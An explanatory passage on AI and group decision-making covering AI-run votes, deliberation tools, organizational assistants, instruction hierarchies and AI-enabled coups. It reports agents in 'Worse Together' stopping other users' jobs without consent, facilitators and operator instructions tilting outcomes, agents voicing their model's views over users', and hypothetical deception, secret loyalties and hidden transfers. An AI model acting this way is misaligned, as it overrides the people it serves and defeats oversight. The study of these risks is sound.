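The second step of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) aggregates the improved people's views, so their majority positions could still contradict one another, however wise each person was. Acting only on very broad agreement works like a supermajority rule and leaves some questions open. If the improved people were still divided into three camps on emissions, CEV would give the AI no policy. Choosing one anyway would require a further rule that nobody had adopted.

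Several recent papers doubt that humanity has a common will. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that wars, trade disputes and competition for resources show that humanity has no coherent set of objectives, so acting for "humanity's best interests" is a mistaken goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover, and argues that the framing of CEV is not very useful. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and calls for AI that supports many people and groups with different goals.

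The evidence from wars shows that humanity is not an agent now. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's proposal, because people who fight from fear or ignorance might want something else if they understood more. But nobody can check what they would want. Members of a parliament can say whether they voted for a decision it announces, but when people object to an AI's account of what they would want if they were wiser, the AI can treat their objections as further evidence that they are not yet wise enough.

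*Position* (2026) responds with a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which applies whatever people might want. These help with almost any goal, and people can check some of them today. Under CEV, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would endorse well-meant deception. The minimum standard forbids this regardless of the AI's conclusion, but otherwise leaves room for different values.

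*Justice After Identity* (2026) centers on which values should govern dealings between people who disagree. The paper treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do but not as the final standard, and warns that one moderate answer can hide groups with incompatible values. This fits humanity's position as a beneficiary. An AI can learn a lot about what helps or harms people by asking them, and it can be honest with all of them. But neither honesty nor a survey of preferences determines which countries should cut their emissions, and any answer an AI gives will favor some of the people it is meant to serve over others.

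## AI as the structure that organizes a group

Humanity lacks the institutions of a group agent, and so do many small groups, often just because nobody has time to run them. Running them means collecting the members' opinions, noticing contradictions, suggesting ways to resolve them, remembering past decisions and speaking for the group. In most organizations a secretary, a chair and a few committees share this work. AI systems can now do much of it, but it is unclear whether the resulting judgments would belong to the group, the AI or whoever operates the AI.

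### A straw vote run by an AI

Suppose that five people own a housing cooperative and ask an AI system to run a straw-vote procedure, in which members vote provisionally and reconsider if the results conflict. This year the cooperative has voted to limit the rent rise to 3 percent and to take out no loans. It has also accepted the treasurer's estimate that a new boiler would require either a rent rise above 3 percent or a loan. It now votes on whether to buy the boiler this year.

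| | Limit the rent rise? | No loans? | Estimate correct? | Buy the boiler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Jamal | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kofi | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lena | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Marek | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's four answers cannot all stand. The AI's work has six parts:

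1. It collects the votes and shows each member how it has worded her position.
2. It checks the record by searching for any way in which all six results could hold at once. There is none.
3. It finds the clash by setting aside one result at a time. Without the vote on cats, the others still conflict, so the AI leaves that vote out, and then does the same with the shed. Without the rent limit, the conflict disappears, so the AI puts that vote back. The same happens with the remaining three.
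4. It proposes repairs, each of which reverses one of the four clashing votes.
5. When the members have chosen, it records which vote they reversed and why.
6. It announces the decision to the residents and, if necessary, orders the boiler.

The members can choose among these repairs:

| Vote to reverse | What the cooperative then does | Who already holds this view |
|---|---|---|
| Rent limit | buys the boiler and raises rents further | Ines |
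| No loans | borrows to buy the boiler | Jamal |
| Treasurer's estimate | buys the boiler from savings | Lena |
| Boiler | waits | Kofi and Marek |

A group always has a choice of how to repair conflicting votes. If the votes become consistent when any one of them is removed, the group can resolve the conflict by reversing any one of them. Four votes that conflict in this way can therefore be repaired in at least four ways.

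An AI that picked a repair by itself would need a rule for doing so, and sensible rules give different results. If it reversed the closest vote, the cooperative would wait, since the boiler won by only three votes to two. Choosing the package nearest to the members' opinions by Hamming distance gives the same result, with a total distance of 6 against 8 for each of the other packages. But if the AI always kept the latest vote, the cooperative would buy the boiler, and the AI would still have to decide who pays. Whoever chooses the rule therefore influences what the cooperative does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a similar argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating people's preferences can move value choices elsewhere without removing them.

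The list of repairs leaves out some options. Nobody has proposed mending the old boiler, so an AI that works only from the recorded votes will not offer it.

### Why checking can be hard

Four yes-or-no questions have only 16 possible combinations of answers, so the AI could test them all. Sixty questions have more than a billion billion, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 36 years. Computer scientists call the general problem satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. This means, roughly, that a consistent combination can be verified quickly once it is found, but no known method is guaranteed to find one, or rule one out, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

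This result concerns the worst case. Practical solving programs skip most combinations and routinely handle problems with many thousands of propositions. Some agendas are easy at any size. If every rule has the form "these facts together require that one", as in the contract doctrine, a program can just follow the chain of consequences. Agendas can be hard when many overlapping rules leave alternatives open, such as "if we close the north office, we must enlarge the east office or the west one", because the program may have to try many combinations.

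Finding which recorded decisions conflict takes up to one further check per decision, so a record of 500 decisions may need 500 further checks. This method finds a set of conflicting decisions that would become consistent if any one of them were removed, though another conflicting set in the same record might be smaller. Finding the smallest set is harder.

The cooperative cannot in general prove that the AI will always work properly. Großmann reports a result by Agarwal that deciding whether a neural network has a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard even for simple networks, and for some more powerful systems no method can decide it in all cases. But the members don't need such a proof for each straw vote, because they can see that the four votes clash and that each repair removes the clash.

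Errors are more likely to come from translating the minutes into propositions. The cooperative might pay for the boiler through heating charges, which would break its rent limit if "rent" includes them but would otherwise be consistent with all its decisions. The AI's reading of "rent" can therefore determine whether those decisions contradict each other.

### Drafting a group's position

Researchers have mostly built AI systems that help people agree on a statement or a choice, not systems that check a group's record for contradictions. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public discussion. It uses two large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe its procedure:

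1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One LLM writes many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. The other LLM predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and overrides the weakest majorities if they run in a circle, selects the best candidates.
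5. The members rank these themselves and criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a revised statement.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The majority was modest, at a little over 56 percent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tests by the machine's designers suggested that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the groups' endorsement of the statements. When the machine revised its statements after criticism, it tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

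The Habermas Machine avoids the discursive dilemma because members compare whole statements instead of voting on each proposition. If every candidate statement is consistent, the winner is too. Like a distance-based rule, it gives up independence. But a distance-based rule selects from all consistent positions, and the Habermas Machine selects only from the statements its drafting model generates.

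The groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues worry that in larger groups, a system that seeks endorsement might write short, bland statements, and that nobody could tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at each level. But if a simple majority prevailed at every level, 216 of the 1,000 residents could settle the result (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters).

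Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at it. A group agent doesn't need its members to agree either, as long as they accept the procedure. A statement that everybody endorses may even be less useful to it. All five owners would probably endorse "The cooperative values warm homes and fair rents", but the treasurer could not use that statement to decide whether to order a boiler.

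### AI representatives for absent members

*Habermolt* (2026), by Low, Duys and colleagues, describes a successor to the Habermas Machine in which AI agents take part on the members' behalf. On a public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions in her absence, submit an opinion, rank the other agents' proposed statements and write its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the rankings. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

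The agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents worked only from their notes than when the opinions followed an interview on the topic. Average text similarity was 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without a topic interview began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests that the agents often expressed the underlying model's views in place of their users', although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from other users.

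Users can correct anything their agents submit, and a weekly email invites them to do so, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that many never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does later, so an error stays in the deliberations that took place before the user found it.

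Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two LLMs as judges. They found that more concrete statements tended to be less representative, meaning that users would be less likely to recognize their own views in them. On a 1-to-5 scale of concreteness, the site's own method scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, while a single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about how representative the specific statements were. In clear-cut comparisons with an ordinary LLM summary, one judge rated them more representative 26 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. The trade-off is plausible, because concrete proposals give people more to reject, but these results are weak evidence of its size.

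### Guiding a discussion

An AI can also leave the decision to the members and only help them talk. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members saw some facts about the candidates, and each member also saw facts that the other two did not. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing what its members knew.

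In some groups, an LLM that had not been given the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued against an early consensus. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of the 46 groups with the LLM (56.5 percent) and 15 of the 46 without it (32.6 percent). The result was the same whether the LLM wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups that received public messages also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7 in groups without the LLM.

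The study counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous, and the LLM made unanimity more likely in general. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgment. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison.

A less welcome effect appeared in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five-minute discussions. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, LLM facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where the money went. One facilitator lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points, and another by 3.8. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made members' unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them in summaries. Participants still preferred having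 a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although speaking turns were no more equal than without one.

Parisi and colleagues did not plan their analysis of individual charities in advance, so the exact figures need confirmation. The result still shows that satisfaction is a poor test of whether an AI has influenced a group's decision. The same is true of a human chair, but one AI system may chair thousands of meetings and bias them all in the same direction.

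An AI's operator can also cause it to favor one side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model.

Training can introduce a subtler tilt. Developers commonly have people choose the better of two AI responses and then train a model to predict those choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in an idealized case this ranks responses as the Borda count does. Under that voting rule, an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose that Ines, Jamal and Lena want a new boiler and that Kofi and Marek want to wait. The boiler wins by 3 points to 2. Now add a paraphrase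 of the proposal to wait, which every member ranks just below the original:

| | Ines, Jamal and Lena | Kofi and Marek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the boiler | 2 points each | 0 points each | 6 |
| Wait | 1 point each | 2 points each | 7 |
| Wait, reworded | 0 points each | 1 point each | 2 |

Waiting now wins, although nobody has changed her mind. LLMs easily produce many versions of the same answer, so if a group lets an AI both draft and score the options, the result could depend on how often the AI rephrased each one. The Schulze method would still choose the boiler, which beats each version of waiting by three votes to two.

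### One agent for everyone, or one each

Hobbes thought that a multitude becomes one through the unity of its representative. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to this with AI agents, using 77 scenarios in which several people wanted something from a shared resource. In some runs a single agent served everybody, while in others each person had their own agent and the agents could usually message one another.

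The resources included a computing budget shared by 4 to 16 researchers, a queue for adding software changes before a deadline, and the full calendar of a clinic that had to fit in urgent patients. The table gives results for Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5. For the budget and the queue, the scores are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, the score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

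| | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with added rules or a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | better than one agent for everyone with 4 or 8 users |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, shared food orders and travel bookings, a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Many team agents placed the order before reading the message about it. When agents had to read their messages first, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without this requirement.

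Larger teams had more trouble. With another Claude model, Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16.

Giving everyone's requests to one agent works much better than leaving separate agents to coordinate on their own. But separate agents with a suitable procedure did even better than the single agent in several settings, which counts against the Hobbesian view that only a single representative can unite a group. However, the researchers knew what would count as success when they wrote the procedures, and ordinary groups would have to work this out for themselves.

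A group can also score high without its members' approval. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and these runs usually scored higher than others of the same scenario. Opus 5 never did this. The score measured how much valuable work the group finished, so it could rise even when an agent overrode someone's wishes.

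*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that shared a goal, unlike the users in *Worse Together*, who wanted different things. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

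Agents working alone tended to favor safety. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model than for the same model working alone. For two other Claude models, the gaps were 35 and 36 points. The gap was much smaller for two less capable models, but in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

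Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part and none looks after the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

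Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make a lead agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the freedom to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

A court that votes on each legal question separately has a similar weakness, because it never votes on whether its judgments are consistent. An AI that checks a group's whole record could point out contradictions. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that it would also need some power to get them fixed, though the researchers tested only Claude models and no human groups.

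### Tool, representative or agent

List argues that group agents and AI systems are both non-human entities that can pursue goals according to their own representations and make a difference to the social world. List also suggests that group agency can be understood as a special case of artificial intelligence. Tests for AI and for group agency are similar too. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behavior could pass for a human's, and Daniel Dennett proposed counting something as an agent if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as one.

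By Dennett's test, both the cooperative and its AI might be agents, so the test doesn't determine which of them decided on the boiler. It is more useful to check whether the decision changes when the members' opinions change but the AI stays the same, and when the AI changes but the members stay the same. If only the members' opinions make a difference, the AI is their tool, but if only the choice of AI does, the AI or its operator is deciding.

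Between these extremes, the AI is a representative in Hobbes's sense. The owners might authorize it to choose any repair that costs less than $5,000, and its choices would then count as theirs, just as the agent's purchases count as the merchant's. But the more they leave to the AI, the more List and Pettit's redundancy objection to Hobbes applies, because the group's attitudes would just be the AI's.

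The existing systems fall at different points on this scale. Members of a Habermas Machine group write the opinions, rank the statements and can object to them. The 36 agents on Habermolt that opened with the same phrase seem to have depended more on their model than on their users. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, the facilitators had a small influence, since the members still divided the money.

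An AI could also join a group as an ordinary member, as AI agents did in the human groups studied in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026). Consensus did not steadily rise or fall as the proportion of AI agents increased. In one range of proportions, groups converged strongly, but on expressions that were more abstract and less rooted in human experience. People in that range also resisted AI-generated expressions less.

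Mixed groups like these cast doubt on anonymity, the condition that all members count equally. This is fair among people because each person exists only once. If AI members could vote, anyone could add copies of the same model until the copies outnumbered the people. A group could avoid this by letting AI members speak but not vote, or by giving each human member one vote to delegate.

It matters who the members are because somebody must answer for what the group does. List argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers build it to be a moral agent or somebody agrees in advance to bear liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that people who are not at fault should not have to pay just so that somebody is liable. It also points out that some of a group's members are suitable people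 to bear responsibility for it because they make up the group, whereas nobody is part of an AI in that way.

This difference shrinks when an organized group adopts an AI as part of its structure. The cooperative's owners chose their AI and can dismiss it, so it is fair to expect them to pay for a boiler it orders within its authority. The reply itself concludes that, under the most plausible scheme, the people who answer for a company would be responsible for its AI's outputs. Blaming the owners would be much less fair if the supplier had secretly changed the AI's instructions.

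### What members must be able to see, contest and refuse

Pettit requires the members of a group agent to play their parts knowingly. For the boiler decision to count as theirs, the owners would need to see how the AI worded their votes, which results clash, every way it found to resolve the clashes and the rule it uses to rank them. Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences so they can correct them. Members would also need to see the operator's instructions, since X's users had no obvious way of knowing why the explanations leaned one way.

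Habermolt shows that a right to object may achieve little if members have to look for mistakes. The cooperative could instead require a majority to approve any repair before it takes effect. This would take up time that the AI was supposed to save. The owners might therefore let the AI settle small matters by itself and ask them about rents, loans and anything that is hard to undo, but it should not decide which matters are small.

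Members must be able to reject all the proposed repairs, add one of their own, or leave the contradiction in place while they think. They must also be able to dismiss the AI by a vote that it does not run. Hobbes's islanders could not dismiss Ruth, and a group that depends on its AI for everything may end up in the same position without having agreed to it. If the only record of the cooperative's decisions is in one company's system, the owners cannot change systems without losing track of their promises. They can avoid this by keeping the votes, their exact wording and the reasons for each repair in a form that a person or another program can read.

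## AI assistants that serve an organization

The cooperative's AI helped the owners reach decisions as a group. Organizations more often use an AI assistant for ordinary work. The assistant is meant to serve the organization, but each instruction comes from an individual member.

Take a charity that runs a shelter for homeless people. It has a charter, a board of three, a director who manages it from day to day, and staff. They share an assistant that can read the charity's files, send email and make payments. Four kinds of conflict can arise:

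| Conflict | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A member's request against the group's policy | A caseworker asks the assistant to send residents' medical records to her home, which the policy forbids | the policy, unless someone with the power to grant an exception does so |
| Two members of equal rank | One manager books the van for Saturday and another cancels the booking | a person above both, or a rule about who controls the van |
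| An officer against the charter | The director orders the assistant to pay a heating bill with money that the charter reserves for a children's room | the charter, because the director's power comes from it |
| The group's own recorded positions | The board has accepted two findings and rejected what follows from them | the board, by whatever procedure it has |

An assistant that always obeyed the highest-ranking person would handle the caseworker's request correctly if it treated the policy as an order from the board. But it would have no answer about the van, would give the director the wrong answer, and would have nobody above the board to obey.

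### The lawyer whose client is the organization

The closest human model for such an assistant is a lawyer who works for an organization. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023), which most US states follow in some form, the lawyer's client is the organization itself, not the people who hire and instruct her. But an organization can act only through people. The Oregon State Bar explains that the lawyer represents the organization as it acts through its "duly authorized constituents", meaning its officers, directors, employees and shareholders, or people in equivalent positions. A state version of the rule reproduced by the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2022) extends the same duties to unincorporated associations, so they would also cover a club.

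The rule works roughly as follows:

1. The lawyer takes direction from whoever has authority over the matter. She normally accepts their decisions even if she thinks them unwise, because policy and business risk are not her responsibility.
2. Suppose she knows that an officer is violating a legal duty to the organization, or breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to it, and that this is likely to injure it substantially. She must then act in the organization's best interest, which usually means referring the matter to a higher authority.
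3. If the matter is serious enough, she takes it to the highest authority. The D.C. Bar notes that this is ordinarily the board, but that the law may sometimes place it elsewhere, for example with a company's independent directors.
4. If the highest authority fails to deal with a clear violation of law that she reasonably believes is reasonably certain to cause substantial injury, the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* lets her disclose confidential information outside the organization, but only as far as she reasonably believes necessary to prevent that injury. The District of Columbia's version does not add this permission.

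A lawyer who learned of the director's order about the heating bill might first ask him to reconsider, and would go to the board if he refused. Once his interests diverged from the charity's, she would also have to tell him that her client was the charity, not him. If she wanted to represent him as well and the conflict rules required the charity's consent, he could not give it himself, and another official or the shareholders would have to.

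None of this requires the charity to have a mind. Fourie describes philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that only individual people literally have intentions, though the law may treat an organization as if it had them. A lawyer who agrees with Velasquez can follow Rule 1.13 as easily as one who agrees with List and Pettit, because both can look up who has the power to decide.

The rule covers the director's order better than the other conflicts. The lawyer cannot use it to decide which manager should have the van, and referring a conflict to the board achieves little if the board's own votes contradict one another.

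The model also falls short because an AI assistant differs from a lawyer. A lawyer's duty to go over an officer's head begins when she knows of a violation, and she can interview people and inspect original documents to find out. An assistant has only the messages and files it is given, so a forged memo could make an honest director look like a thief. An assistant also has no license to lose for serious misconduct, as a lawyer does. If the director fires a lawyer for going to the board, the rule requires her to do what she reasonably believes necessary to make sure the board learns of the firing, but an assistant that the director has replaced cannot notify the board.

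### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency determines when one person's act binds another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do the act. The principal needn't have mentioned the act itself, so someone the charity appoints to run its kitchen may buy food without being told to.

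Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's words or actions. Suppose the charity has paid for the kitchen manager's orders for years, then privately forbids her to place any more. If she orders from the usual supplier, who doesn't know about the ban, the charity must pay. Hobbes would have made the supplier bear the loss if it had failed to ask about her commission.

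An assistant should therefore ask two questions about an instruction: whether the person giving it has actual authority over the matter, and what outsiders will reasonably conclude if the assistant acts. A director who may not spend the children's room money cannot give an assistant permission to spend it. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, but an organization can still be responsible for what its program tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer because its website's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Another page of the website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have trusted that page over the chatbot.

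### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two developers publish documents that describe whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026, version dated January 21, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, distinguishes three kinds of principal, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its platform, and the users of those products. Claude should generally follow the operator when an operator and a user conflict, but operators may not turn it against the users it is serving. If the charity is the operator and its instructions include the policy on medical records, the caseworker cannot cancel the policy just by asking.

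The constitution also covers products with several users. An operator can specify which users have authority over which matters, such as by putting one person in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Claude should follow this division, as an employee would in a complex organization. This would settle the dispute over the van if the charity had said who controls it.

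According to *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's decisions are those its "official processes for legitimate decision-making" produce. An Anthropic executive who gives Claude an order outside those processes does not speak for the company. The chapter thus treats Anthropic as a body with official positions of its own, not simply as the people who work there. The constitution gives no similar account of how an operator makes decisions, so in practice whoever writes the operator's instructions speaks for the operator.

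OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Instructions from developers, meaning the customers who build applications on OpenAI's models.
4. Instructions from users.
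5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

Quoted text, uploaded files and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it to them. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the one in the later message replaces the one in the earlier message.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organized around five values, on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the same division of labor, in which developers direct applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

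This ranking works well for the caseworker if the charity puts its policy in the developer's instructions. But if the two managers write to the assistant in one conversation, both are users, and the assistant gives the van to whoever wrote last. If the charter is only a file in the charity's records, it has no authority of its own and ranks below an order typed by the director, who is a user. The assistant may still treat the charter as evidence of what the charity wants, and the developer's instructions can tell it to obey the charter. Without such an instruction, the assistant ranks a sentence by the channel it arrives through, whatever its author's standing in the charity.

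Neither document treats a customer organization as much more than the people who instruct the model, although Anthropic's rules for multiple users let an operator describe its internal structure. This is understandable, because the developer of a general product cannot know how thousands of organizations divide power. Each organization therefore has to translate its own charter into instructions.

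The assistant also differs from a lawyer in how it ranks its developer. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany observes that Claude's constitution openly gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users and operators. A lawyer may not put another party's interests ahead of her client's without the client's informed consent, and sometimes not even then. Some of Anthropic's precedence is for safety, so that it can correct a faulty model, but a charity using the assistant still cannot assume that the assistant's loyalty to it comes first.

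### Tests of conflicting instructions

Most published tests concern instructions of different rank. *IHEval* (2025), by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, and in some of them a higher-ranking instruction contradicts a lower-ranking one. Every model they tested did much worse when instructions conflicted. The best open-weight model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly.

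In *Control Illusion* (2025), Yilin Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of simple, conflicting formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals and writing in lower case. Placing one instruction in the higher-ranking position did not reliably make the models follow it. They were influenced more by claims that an instruction came from someone with more authority or expertise, or that it had majority support. If that carries over to offices, an assistant might give a chief executive's casual remark more weight than a written policy that formally outranks it.

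OpenAI reports that GPT-5 and later models follow the Model Spec more consistently than its earlier models. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained a small version of GPT-5 on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, and its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

These scores measure whether a model obeys a ranking that somebody else has fixed, so they are little help with the two managers, who have equal rank. The closest evidence on such users comes from *Worse Together*, in which some agents stopped other users' jobs without consent while the group finished more valuable work. An assistant that maximizes the charity's total output might likewise give the van to whichever manager's errand seemed more useful, though nobody had given it the power to choose between them. The remaining conflict is between the board's own votes, and scores for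 following instructions can't resolve it.

### A chair, a deposit and three votes

The charity is considering a building for a second shelter. Its policy is to buy the building if and only if it is structurally sound and the charity can afford it. Let p be "the building is sound" and q be "the charity can afford it". The board votes as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia (chair) | yes | yes | yes |
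| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Petra | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Nadia then writes to the assistant: "The board has found that the building is sound and that we can afford it. Pay the $40,000 deposit by five o'clock." A majority accepted each finding, but the board also voted two to one against the claim that both are true.

What the assistant should do depends on the charity's rules:

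| What the rules provide | Has the charity decided to buy? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The board uses a premise-based procedure, with p and q as the premises | yes | pay, if Nadia may order payments |
| The chair decides for the charity after hearing the board | yes, because Nadia has | pay, and record that the decision was hers |
| The chair only announces the board's decisions | no | hold the payment and tell the whole board |
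| Nothing | no | hold the payment and tell the whole board |

Under a premise-based procedure, the votes on p and q decide the outcome and the third vote has no effect. If Omar emails the assistant to stop the payment, his message is one member's opinion. He and Petra can call another meeting, since two of the three members oppose the purchase. The assistant should check that the charity adopted the procedure and named its premises before the vote. If Nadia named them afterwards, she may have picked premises that gave the result she wanted.

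If Nadia is the charity's spokesperson, it matters whether she has the power to decide for it. A chair with that power is in Ruth's position on Hobbes's island, and the contradiction among the members' votes doesn't matter because they were only advising her. But many chairs only run meetings and report the results. Such a chair can report all three results accurately but has no power to drop one of them.

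If the charity has no rule, an assistant cannot find its position on the purchase in the minutes. The votes are compatible with buying the building, with judging it unsound and with judging it too expensive, depending on which result the board gives up. An assistant that paid because Nadia "must have meant" the board's real view would be making the board's decision for it.

Holding the payment also carries a risk, since the seller may accept another offer at five o'clock. If the assistant has permission to contact the seller, it could ask him for more time. It could also prepare the payment so that it can go out at once, and write to all three members explaining the clash and the ways to resolve it. Writing only to Nadia would let her decide which solutions the others heard about. If the deposit were refundable, paying it would leave the board more options than refusing, but somebody would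 still need authority to spend the money.

A mistaken payment may be hard to undo. If the board has let Nadia negotiate with the seller for months, the seller may reasonably believe she can commit the charity. The charity could then be bound by a contract that its board never decided to sign.

### Loyalty to a leader and loyalty to the institution

Some assistants will obey whoever is in charge. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine the extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader took over their work, the leader would no longer need to persuade anybody. They also warn that developers or others could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and that a small group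 could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

People's reluctance to carry out orders can matter, as it did in South Korea. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, its members still managed to meet and vote to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed this partly to citizens' resistance and partly to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Machines that obeyed only the president might have carried out those orders more actively.

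The charity faces the same problem on a small scale. An assistant loyal to the director could move the money for the children's room and omit the transfer from the financial summary it writes for the board. An accountant asked to do this might refuse or tell somebody. Askell and colleagues apply the same idea in Claude's constitution. They ask Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and they forbid it to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society.

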